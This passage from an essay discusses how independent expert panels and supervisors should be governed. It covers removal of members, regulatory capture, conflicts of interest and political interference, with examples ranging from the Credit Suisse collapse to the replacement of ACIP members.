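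Letting members remove each other also has risks. On a five-member body, three allies could expel the other two one at a time, since three is a majority of the remaining four. If industry captured most of the members, nobody outside the body could remove them. The International Narcotics Control Board has a better rule, because the board and the governments can dismiss a member only together and only on a ground that the treaty recognises.

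A supervisor that is independent of both industry and politicians may still fail to act. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years. It used many of those powers, but not the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor also depends on the supervised firm for information and for people who understand it. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this as a problem that rules can reduce but not remove, and suggest a cooling-off period before anyone moves between jobs at the supervisor and the laboratory. The EU's panel has no such rule for former employees of AI companies.

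Experts also have interests that do not come from industry. An AI safety researcher may find it easier to raise money if models look dangerous, and a scientist who has published a prediction may be slow to give it up. Drug research has the same problem, since Nutt took part in all five expert-panel rankings. A body cannot exclude everyone with a stake in the answer, because almost everyone who knows the subject has one. It can publish its experts' interests and, as IARC does, let those with the most serious conflicts explain the evidence without judging it.

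An official who wants a different finding should not decide which conflicts of interest disqualify an expert. Kennedy accused ACIP of being too close to industry and then replaced all seventeen members, without a hearing to test the charge against each of them. An ethics officer who answered to the legislature could examine complaints one member at a time and publish the results. If a complaint were sound, the committee would lose only that member.
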